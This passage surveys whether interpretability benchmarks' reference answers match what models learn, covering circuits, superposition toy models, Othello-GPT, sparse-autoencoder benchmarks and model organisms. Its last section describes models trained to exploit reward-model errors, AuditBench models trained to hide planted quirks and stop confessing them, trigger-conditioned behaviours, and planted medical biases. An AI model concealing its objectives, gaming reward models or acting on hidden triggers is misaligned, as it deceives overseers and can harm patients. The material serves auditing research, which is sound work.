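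Other results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggest that stricter tests lead to more agreement between runs. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tested attention heads. The edges common to all runs made up 4% of the edges found in at least one run with zero ablation, and 29% with interchange interventions. When they used another method to learn circuits, the lowest overlap between runs was 6% if the circuit only had to get the right answer, and 34% if it had to match the model's full output.

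The circuits also show signs of a common core. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Removing just three of them from the circuits reduced accuracy to about 52%, close to guessing, and a search barred from using those three found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Chen, Jin and colleagues reply that the search could succeed without the three edges when it treated the two possible name orders separately. That shows that no edge is essential to every version of the task, but the model may still have one main way of handling the task as a whole.

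In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a sequence of words starts to repeat and the model has to supply the next word. They varied how common the words were and ran ACDC three times for each condition, producing 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different edges, which might suggest that the models copy rare words differently.

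The evidence supported a shared mechanism instead. Edges found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words had the effects expected if the models represented both in the same way. Repeated searches under the same condition also produced different edges, so much of the variation came from the search.

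Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, using one cue for copying from the prompt and another for answering from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests did not cover differences between token positions or between features within a component, so the models might still treat rare words differently at that level.

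Overlap also depends on the units being compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two models' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than at random, but the overlap was high among the ten highest-scoring attention heads. Many heads had tied scores, however, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. A rule that always favoured lower-numbered heads, for example, would choose many of the same heads in two unrelated models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

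*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a similar contrast between circuits for different tasks in the same model. In the Gemma-2 models, the circuits that one discovery method found for any two tasks shared at least 62% of their components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for naming who receives something had exactly the same components. The overlap in individual neurons was at most 19% in every model tested, except between two closely related tests. A benchmark that scores whole components could therefore give full marks to a circuit found for the wrong task.

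A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how the circuit is run. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's listed edges. A designer who used the shortcut to check a reference circuit could therefore approve a list of edges that does not work on its own.

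### Accept any valid circuit, or test more strictly?

One response is to accept every circuit that passes a stated test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that a method report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of an arbitrary one. When "A or B" is tested only by ablation, the method should report that either path is enough. Some graph benchmarks already do something similar by counting the best match among several valid paths.

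This works when the designer can list the valid answers. Nobody can do that for an ordinary language model, so the benchmark would have to run each submitted circuit and test it. Passing the test then becomes the standard for correctness, and a method can be trained to pass it, as the search in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* was. The benchmark also needs a limit on circuit size, because the whole model always passes.

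Stricter tests can reduce the number of valid answers. In the "A or B" network, two more interventions left only one valid answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving components out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation that differs in other ways.

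Researchers seldom know in advance which interventions will separate two explanations. Two paths may overlap only on certain inputs, and even interchange interventions did not separate the two XOR algorithms. Designers of planted benchmarks have an advantage over most researchers because they know which alternatives they were trying to exclude and can intervene on those.

Others would stop requiring a unique explanation. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, so two incompatible explanations can both be good. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

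An explanation that names only A may be enough to predict the output of the "A or B" network on ordinary inputs. But stopping the network from outputting 1 requires knowing about both paths, because disabling A alone has no effect. So even on the pragmatic view, one answer can be better than the others once the purpose is specific enough. The purpose of a safety benchmark is often to find or remove a behaviour, so the complete circuit {A, B} is the better reference there.

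### What one reference can still measure

A benchmark with one reference circuit can measure recovery reliably if the designer specifies the ablation, inputs and units of comparison, and only one circuit passes under those conditions. X-Proportion with matching ablations comes close, because its program is known and its circuit is small.

When several circuits could pass, a match is more informative than a mismatch. Unless the planted circuit is easy to guess, a high score is good evidence that the method has found something real, because it is unlikely to return the right ten edges among thousands by chance. A low score could mean that the method failed or that it found another valid circuit. Running the returned circuit and the reference through the same test helps to distinguish these cases. If the returned circuit fails where the reference passes, the method has made a mistake. If both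 pass, the low score shows only that the method found a different circuit from the one the designer planted.

Rankings of methods require more caution because the methods may use different ablations. A benchmark with a zero-ablation reference favours methods that search with zero ablation. On X-Proportion, this advantage was bigger than the gap often seen between competing methods in benchmarks.

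## Do toy models and synthetic feature sets contain the structure they were built to show?

Researchers also build test models to display a general phenomenon rather than one particular circuit. The most studied phenomenon is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference. Computation in superposition is the further idea that a layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Small examples of this would make good tests, because a method that explains a network neuron by neuron should fail on them.

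Because designers can't insert superposition directly, they usually train a network on a task that seems to require it. They then take good performance as a sign that the network uses superposition, but the network may perform well without it.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a toy model to test attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and is designed so that each input needs as few of them as possible. The test network has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time and the rest between −1 and 1. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

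A fixed random matrix, W_E, gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this space and adds its results back to it. The transpose of W_E converts the total into 100 outputs. Because the inputs also pass straight through, the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

With 50 neurons, the naive strategy is to compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy, and APD found components for all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues counted APD's result as a success on a model with known mechanisms. But they doubted the model truly computed in superposition, because they suspected its solution depended too little on how sparse the inputs were. They called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

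The error of the naive strategy is easy to derive. An active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If the network ignores that input's ReLU, its error is zero for negative values and x for positive ones, so the average squared error is

1/2 × (integral of x² from 0 to 1) = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

Half the functions have this error and half have none, which gives an average of 1/12, or 0.0833.

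### How the embedding changed the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had a second job. Let W_E have 1,000 rows and 100 columns, so that each column is the direction of one input. The network's output is then

W_Eᵀ(W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)) = W_Eᵀ W_E x + W_Eᵀ W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

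where W_in and W_out are the neurons' input and output weights. The first term on the right is the part that passes straight through, and the second is what the neurons contribute. The total should equal x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to produce

ReLU(x) + x − W_Eᵀ W_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_Eᵀ W_E

where I is the identity matrix. The order of the product matters. W_Eᵀ W_E is a 100 × 100 matrix and can multiply the 100 inputs, but W_E W_Eᵀ is 1,000 × 1,000 and can't. Bhagat and colleagues write the second order in their main text, which would be right only if W_E stored each direction as a row. The derivation in their appendix gives the order used here.

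M would be zero if the 100 directions were exactly perpendicular, but random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03. Suppose two directions overlap by this much and only the first input is active, with a value of 1. The direct path correctly delivers 1 to the first output, but it also delivers 0.03 to the second, where the target is 0. The neurons have to contribute −0.03 there to cancel the error. In effect, they train on labels that mix every input with all the others.

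To test whether this mixing explained the low error, Bhagat and colleagues removed the embedding and trained 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M. With the M that an embedding would produce, they reproduced the original results. With M = 0, the error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. With random matrices, the error fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again.

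The network's advantage depends on the mixing itself, which was not just a training aid that helped it find a way to compute all 100 ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean labels, its error immediately returned to the naive level.

They also found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to about 50 directions that M strengthens. Algebra suggests why this helps. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the target is x/2 + Mx. Without mixing, this part is equally strong in every direction, and 50 neurons can cover only half of it. Mixing strengthens it in some directions and weakens it in others, so neurons that cover the strong directions leave less of it uncovered.

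This is probably only part of the explanation. Bhagat and colleagues set a network's weights by hand from a factorisation of M. That network beat the naive figure but not the trained network, whose weights were also sparser. They say that they did not fully reverse-engineer the model. The 0.0833 baseline also strictly applies only to clean labels, and they did not work out how well the naive strategy could do if adjusted for the mixing.

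APD's result is weaker evidence than it first seemed. It still shows that the components used much the same neurons as the trained network did for each input, because that comparison doesn't depend on why the network had a low error. But it no longer shows that APD can separate functions computed in superposition. A rival method that returned 50 directions shaped by the mixing would have looked like a failure, although it might have described the network better.

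### A second attempt with a different loss

Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on both papers, then helped build a version that seems to contain what the first one lacked. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct path from inputs to outputs, which makes M zero and the target exactly ReLU(x). The network still learned only half the functions when trained on squared error. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error.

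Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and have an error of 1 on another, or have an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so squared error is lower when the network neglects one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so the fourth-power loss is lower when the two functions share the error. With every exponent Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried from 2.5 to 8, the network spread its error almost evenly over all 100 functions. Under the fourth-power loss, the best baseline without superposition did about 26 times worse than the trained network.

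Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve sets. The sets overlap little, so the output weights can recover the active input from the set of neurons that fire. To test this, they copied the activations produced by one input onto the neurons belonging to another, for every pair with sets of equal size. The network's strongest output always corresponded to the input whose neurons received the copied activations.

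Given the set of neurons assigned to each input, three numbers describe most of the network: one weight for neurons in an input's set, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. A network rebuilt from this description had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one. The remaining gap comes from differences between individual weights that are only partly understood. The particular sets seem to matter little, since artificial sets with small overlaps did equally well.

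They plan to use the model as ground truth for testing APD and other methods. This model is a better candidate than the original because its labels contain no hidden second task and the reference comes from studying the trained network. A benchmark could reasonably test whether a method finds the sets of neurons. It would be less reasonable to penalise a method for departing from the three-number description, since the trained network departs from it too. It is unknown whether deeper networks, or tasks more complex than a list of separate ReLUs, lead to the same solution.

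### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Even when a model clearly contains the information its designer expects, it may organise that information differently. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of moves, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

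To see whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can use only weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. A probe with a hidden layer of its own was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

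*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% with black and white.

Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 when a square holds a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 when it holds one of the opponent's. On black's turn, 1 means black, but on white's turn it means white. A linear probe for black can't reverse its weight every turn to match. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 47% of the squares. If it guessed the colours of the rest, it would be right on about 74% of all squares, close to what the black-and-white probes achieved.

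Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They altered the activations to change a disc's owner and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

The black-and-white labels described the board correctly, and the model contained the information needed to recover them, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the model's features. A sparse autoencoder might have a unit that fires exactly when a certain square is "mine". If black and white are equally common on that square and take turns moving, half the unit's firings occur on black discs, and it detects half of all black discs. Its F1 score for "black" is therefore 0.5, although it matches the model's own feature perfectly.

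### Feature benchmarks built on board states

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used Othello-GPT and a similar chess model to evaluate sparse autoencoders. It avoided this problem by taking activations only from the point just before white's move, so "mine" always meant white.

They scored the autoencoders in two ways. For coverage, they found the unit that best detects each property on a list, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they identified units that are at least 95% precise for some property, then tried to rebuild whole boards from them. The table shows the best scores for the pieces on each square.

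| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The comparison with random networks shows that the autoencoders found structure the models had learned. The gap between 0.52 and 0.95 is harder to interpret. A unit that fires only for a common arrangement of three discs is precise for all three squares, so it helps with reconstruction, but it misses most other boards with any one of those discs, so it adds little to coverage. The linear probes show that information about each square is available along a direction, but not that the model treats each square as a separate feature. Low coverage could therefore mean either that the autoencoders missed the model's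 features or that the model's features are not the ones on the list.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. Later work on Othello-GPT gives reasons to take this concern seriously. Nanda and colleagues had already found that the model represents which discs the last move flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds a probe for whether a square was just played. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), squares and colours are distinct concepts in the game, and using a separate probe for each square ignores this structure.

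The board representation may not fully explain how the model predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board state. Altering the board directions still changed its predictions late in the game, so the researchers suspect the model uses several circuits at once.

### Do autoencoders prefer the planted features?

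Researchers can avoid doubts about a trained model by generating the activations themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, make a few features active at random, and add them up, so the true features are known by construction. But an autoencoder is trained only on the sums, and its training objective favors accurate reconstruction with few or weakly active units, which is a different goal from finding the planted features.

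Suppose the feature "dog" is active only when "animal" is, and both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. An autoencoder with one unit for each feature needs a total activation of 2 to represent a dog. If one unit instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent the same dog with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. When the loss penalises total activation, the combined unit therefore gives a lower loss, but a benchmark that checks for the two original directions will give the autoencoder a lower score for learning it.

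Plascencia (2026) tested when this happens in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, following an experiment specified in a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The activations contained 256 features in 64 dimensions. About eight would be active at once if none were nested, as dog is within animal. Plascencia varied the share of nested features, the penalty and the number of units. An autoencoder counted as recovering the features if each one had its own unit with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In 200 training runs across ten settings, no autoencoder recovered all the features or merged two of them. Only 0.42% of the features had a matching unit.

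The reconstructions were still nearly perfect. This was possible because, on average, between 75 and 123 units were active at once, more than the number of dimensions in the space. With that many active units, an autoencoder can reproduce almost any activation, whether or not its units match the planted features.

Doubling the training hardly changed the results in the setting Plascencia tested. Another 3,300 runs, covering all 165 settings with a more usual training procedure, also produced no recoveries or merges, though a third of them had only 128 units and could not have recovered 256 features. The theory that predicts merging concerns two features and ideally chosen activations, whereas a real autoencoder computes its activations in a single step. Plascencia leaves open whether the lack of merging is due to this single-step computation, the larger number of features or the course of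 training.

The experiment used the oldest common type of sparse autoencoder, so it is weaker evidence about newer ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four newer types in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of units and average number of active units. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

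The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. This shows that the features were recoverable from the data, so a mistaken reference doesn't explain why the other three failed. TopK keeps a fixed number of units active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. BatchTopK's rule suits the data better, because the true number of active features varied between inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

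TopK did worse when some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in language models. It then recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7% to 9% for the other three types, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Learning a rare feature reduces an autoencoder's average error only slightly.

### Do real activations look like this?

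A poor result on synthetic features matters for language models only if the synthetic activations resemble the models' activations. Interference is one property to compare. If an autoencoder measures a feature by how far the activation points in that feature's direction, the other active features add noise. Relative to the feature's own strength, this noise is roughly √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions.

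For the data of Korznikov and colleagues, that is √(20/100), or 0.45. At this level, about 40 inactive features would typically look at least as strong as an active one, twice the number that are really active. A network that represented its features like this would have trouble using them. The corresponding level for Plascencia's data without nesting is about 0.35. An unrealistic amount of interference could make autoencoders look worse than they are, though interference isn't the only thing that matters, since TopK succeeded at the higher level.

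In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make synthetic activations more realistic. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once, which gives a noise level of about 0.21. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds are arranged in trees, such as animal, dog and golden retriever, where a specific feature can be active only if the more general one is.

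Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each autoencoder unit on how well it detected the planted feature it matched best. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was available. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which chooses its active units one at a time, had the best reconstructions but poor features. As the researchers increased the overlap between planted features, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse.

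The autoencoders had only 4,096 units, so they could not have found all 16,384 features. With so few units, training on reconstruction error favours units that blend several features over units that each match one planted feature, because a blend reduces the error more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and treat it as the problem to solve, since autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer units than the model has features. That is fair if the aim is to find better training methods, but a score of 0.88 does not show that the autoencoder failed to minimise its own loss.

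Several of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on synthetic data match what researchers see on language models. Matryoshka autoencoders learn good features despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but learn worse features, and supervised classifiers beat both. This is some evidence that the synthetic data is realistic, although quite different data might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should be correlated, and they warn of "unknown unknowns". They also assume that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts.

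The benchmark's designers, like those of compiled transformers, regard it as a minimum test. This view is most convincing for problems that real activations are likely to share, such as nesting.

### Using known features to test other metrics

Synthetic features can also show whether the metrics used on language models measure what researchers want. Korznikov and colleagues gave a reason to doubt those metrics by training autoencoders on real activations with some of the weights fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their units were, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. But because the real features in those activations weren't known, nobody could tell how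 many of them either kind of autoencoder had found.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check three metrics from SAEBench, a widely used test suite. Sparse probing measures how well a few units predict a concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data where all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after switching off the units most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the units associated with one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

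Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic activations and compared their scores on each metric with how closely their units matched the planted directions. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The number of units is how many the probe uses or the test switches off.

| Metric | Fewest units | More units | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed concepts (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
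| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At the standard setting of ten units, TPP scores were unrelated to the quality of the features. SCR looks reasonable at the same setting, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built by hand below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The hand-built autoencoder's units matched the 4,096 most common planted features and fired exactly when they should.

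This is a sound use of planted features because a metric of feature quality should give the perfect autoencoder the top score, whether or not training would ever produce it. SCR failed to do so. It remains uncertain how well the synthetic tasks represent the real ones. SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the synthetic data, so no single figure is very reliable.

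Chanin found similar evidence in a real language model by training autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and measuring them repeatedly during training. With 500 units switched off, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. Sparse probing did better overall, but on simple tasks with 16 units, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

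### A correct mechanism with a wrong explanation

In the compressed-computation model, the designers misjudged what the network was doing. A toy model from Anthropic illustrates the reverse, in which the mechanism is certain and an explanation that fits the data is wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

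y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The formula fully defines the network, so its mechanism is known. Olah then trained a transcoder to imitate it. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so its units should describe what the layer computes. On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right units, with one for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side.

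Olah then repeated one data point, whose first three inputs are 1 and the rest 0, until it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a new unit that recognises this point and produces the whole answer for it. The layer has no such unit and treats the repeated point like any other. Memorising the point lowers the transcoder's penalty on activity because one active unit can replace three. Olah found that memorisation requires both the repetition and the pressure to use few units.

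Suppose the new unit adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and sends the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated point it gives 3 − 2 = 1 for each, which is correct. If the third input drops to 0.9, the layer's outputs become 1, 1 and 0.9, but the transcoder's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 if its other units stay off. The transcoder therefore matches the layer's outputs perfectly on the repeated point but doesn't compute them the way the layer does.

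Small changes to the input reveal this by showing which outputs depend on which inputs, whereas a low reconstruction error on the training data would not reveal it. Olah therefore penalised any difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. With this penalty, the memorising unit disappeared, although some other units remained slightly distorted.

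Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that an exact match is the right goal for real models. If features share neurons, activating one feature also slightly affects the others, and a good explanation might leave those effects out. Real models probably also memorise some data points, in which case a unit like this would be correct. In the toy model, the formula shows whether it is. For a language model, researchers would have to check whether the layer itself responds to the memorised point as the unit implies.

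## What do language models fine-tuned with a planted behaviour actually learn?

A model organism comes with a short description of what its designers trained into it, such as "mentions submarines in military contexts". A benchmark scores a tool on whether the tool leads an investigator to that description. The score is fair only if the model shows the behaviour and the condition in the description is what triggers it. For the result to apply to other models, the organism must also store the behaviour roughly as a model would after learning it in ordinary training.

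Designers nearly always check that the model shows the planted behaviour. All eleven earlier projects compared in *How to train your model organism* reported how often the behaviour appeared, but only one fully reported whether the model's activations still looked natural.

### Transcripts, documents and preferences

The most direct way to plant a behaviour is transcript distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on conversations where an assistant shows the behaviour. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had another model play an assistant with that behaviour and collected 3,000 of its conversations. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the fine-tuned model would act normally most of the time.

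Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains a model on text about the behaviour. For the same benchmark, the designers generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. The fine-tuned model shows the behaviour when its system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a chat) identifies it as PRISM-4.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. A pair used to plant the submarine quirk would have a preferred reply that mentions submarines and a rejected one that doesn't.

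Training on documents plants a belief, and the behaviour follows only if the model acts on that belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go by checking whether an implanted fact carried over to related questions, survived a challenge, and was represented internally like facts the model had learned normally. Facts implanted through document training often passed these tests. But those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were often brittle, and their internal representations differed from those of genuine knowledge.

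One widely used model organism has learned false facts about baking, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F, about 100 degrees too hot. A model could give that figure whenever asked for the temperature and still predict that a cake baked at 450°F will burn. The planting would look completely successful on a test that only covers the temperature.

AuditBench adds a training stage because many of its models admitted their planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues removed the admissions from conversations and trained the models on what remained. For half the models, they also used the original confessions as negative examples, with a method called KTO, which made those models more secretive. They regard the early confessions as extra evidence that the planting had worked. This evidence is weak for models trained on documents, because the documents state the behaviour outright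 and a model could repeat them whether or not it behaves that way. Most of the models trained on transcripts did not confess reliably even before this stage.

### How benchmarks score auditing tools

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, which rate a model's replies during training. They then ran an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of the teams found it.

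The researchers checked what they had planted more thoroughly than most. They taught the model about many errors that reward models make, but rewarded it for exploiting only some of them. It also exploited some of the others. A model that had learned only the rewarded habits would not be expected to do that, so the result supports the claim that the model learned the intended objective as well as the behaviour.

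People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AuditBench's AI investigator examined each organism 16 times with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has the organism continue many pieces of raw text. How the organism was trained mattered about as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% on organisms trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on organisms trained on transcripts and then with KTO.

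Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether each fine-tuned model shows its planted behaviour by generating 50 scenarios designed to elicit it and having another model judge the replies. Because the behaviour should appear in all 50 scenarios, the resulting strength score alone doesn't measure whether the behaviour is limited to the intended circumstances. For example, one planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, and a model that praised everybody would pass this test. The designers did include borderline scenarios in the training transcripts to make the behaviour selective, and they report separate checks for unintended behaviours.

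Pando plants decision rules in language models, so an investigator has to predict what the fine-tuned model will answer. One language model sees ten of the fine-tuned model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and writes a rule. A second language model applies that rule to 90 other cases. When the fine-tuned models had not been trained to explain themselves, the ten answers alone gave 75.0% accuracy, and the best tool, a gradient method called RelP, raised this to 79.7%. Most of the other interpretability tools made little difference.

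Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their planted rule on more than 95% of 2,000 new inputs, in a format that did not occur in training. Between 88% and 92% of the models passed, and they replaced the rest. This is a strong check because the ten fields vary independently, so a model cannot infer one from another. For example, if a rule's decision tree uses four fields and each question divides the cases in half, there are 16 groups, each with 6.25% of the cases. A model that ignored a final question whose two answers lead to different outputs would get a whole group wrong, so its accuracy would be at most 93.75% and it would fail.

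The designers were still wrong about one detail, their claim that a tree with a given number of levels always produces a rule that depends on exactly that many fields. *How to train your model organism* found exceptions, which occur because the answers at the ends of the branches are random. For example, a two-level tree might check whether a car is used and then whether it has leather seats, but give "yes" for every used car and "no" for every new one, so the seats don't affect the answer.

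Between a third and two thirds of balanced two-level rules should depend on only one field. A two-level tree has four leaves, and a balanced rule assigns "yes" to two of them, so there are six possible arrangements. In two of these, only the first field matters. In two more, only the second matters, provided both branches split it at the same point. Among the 20 two-level rules that the paper examined, one field was enough to reproduce ten.

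Zhong and colleagues counted a field as relevant only if changing its value altered the output more than 1% of the time. If they had taken the relevant fields from the planted trees instead, they would have marked correct explanations of those models as incomplete.

### Does the planted condition set off the behaviour?

*How to train your model organism* uses two rates to test the condition:

r = share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the behaviour

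r_c = the same share on prompts without the trigger

The paper applies them to three model organisms built on Llama 3.1 8B, each with a planted medical bias. One is meant to choose low doses for Asian patients, another to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis.

Suppose a designer writes 100 dosage questions in two versions, one about an Asian patient and one about a white patient. The model chooses the low dose for the Asian patient in 90 questions and for the white patient in 85. It has mainly learned to choose low doses, because it must have chosen the low dose in both versions of at least 75 questions (90 + 85 − 100), and the patient's race makes little difference overall. Judged by r alone, however, the planting has succeeded.

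An investigator who reports that the model gives low doses to everyone has described it well but would score badly against the reference answer, "gives Asian patients low doses". A tool that only displays prominent words from the question might show "Asian" and lead another investigator to the expected answer. The benchmark would then reward the tool for highlighting a word that hardly affects the model's output.

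For the age and race biases, the paper required r to be at least 60% and r_c at most 30%. The limit on r_c can't be zero because the biased answer is sometimes medically correct, as it was in about a quarter of the age questions without the trigger. Of 603 trained models, 163 met the requirements for their bias. The researchers deliberately tried a wide range of training settings, so this result doesn't estimate how often published organisms fail.

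In one set of twelve models trained by DPO to have the age bias, the average rate of choosing aggressive treatment was 63% for young patients, who were the trigger, and 34% for other patients. The original model's rates were 30% and 23%. Training therefore raised the rate by 33 points for young patients and by 11 points for the others, even though the training data included examples of older patients with the correct answer. These models had learned some of the planted condition and some general preference for aggressive treatment.

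A low r_c is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the explanations that the designer's change would reveal. The "young" patients in the age bias are all 19, 23 or 28, so a model that reacts only to those three numbers would have the same two rates as one that reacts to youth. Asking about patients aged 21 and 26 would distinguish the two models. Similarly, an image network may detect only the colour of a square trigger.

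Szablewski and colleagues tested their model organisms on general prompts unrelated to the planted context. The quirk appeared in 0.14% of replies on average, and in no more than 1.0% for any directly trained model, compared with 0.02% for ordinary models. These low rates rule out a model that mentions submarines all the time. They don't show that "military" describes the trigger correctly, because a model triggered by ships or the history of wars would also rarely mention submarines on general prompts. For AuditBench's document-trained models, the name PRISM-4 in the system prompt is arguably part of the trigger too, although the behaviour descriptions omit it.

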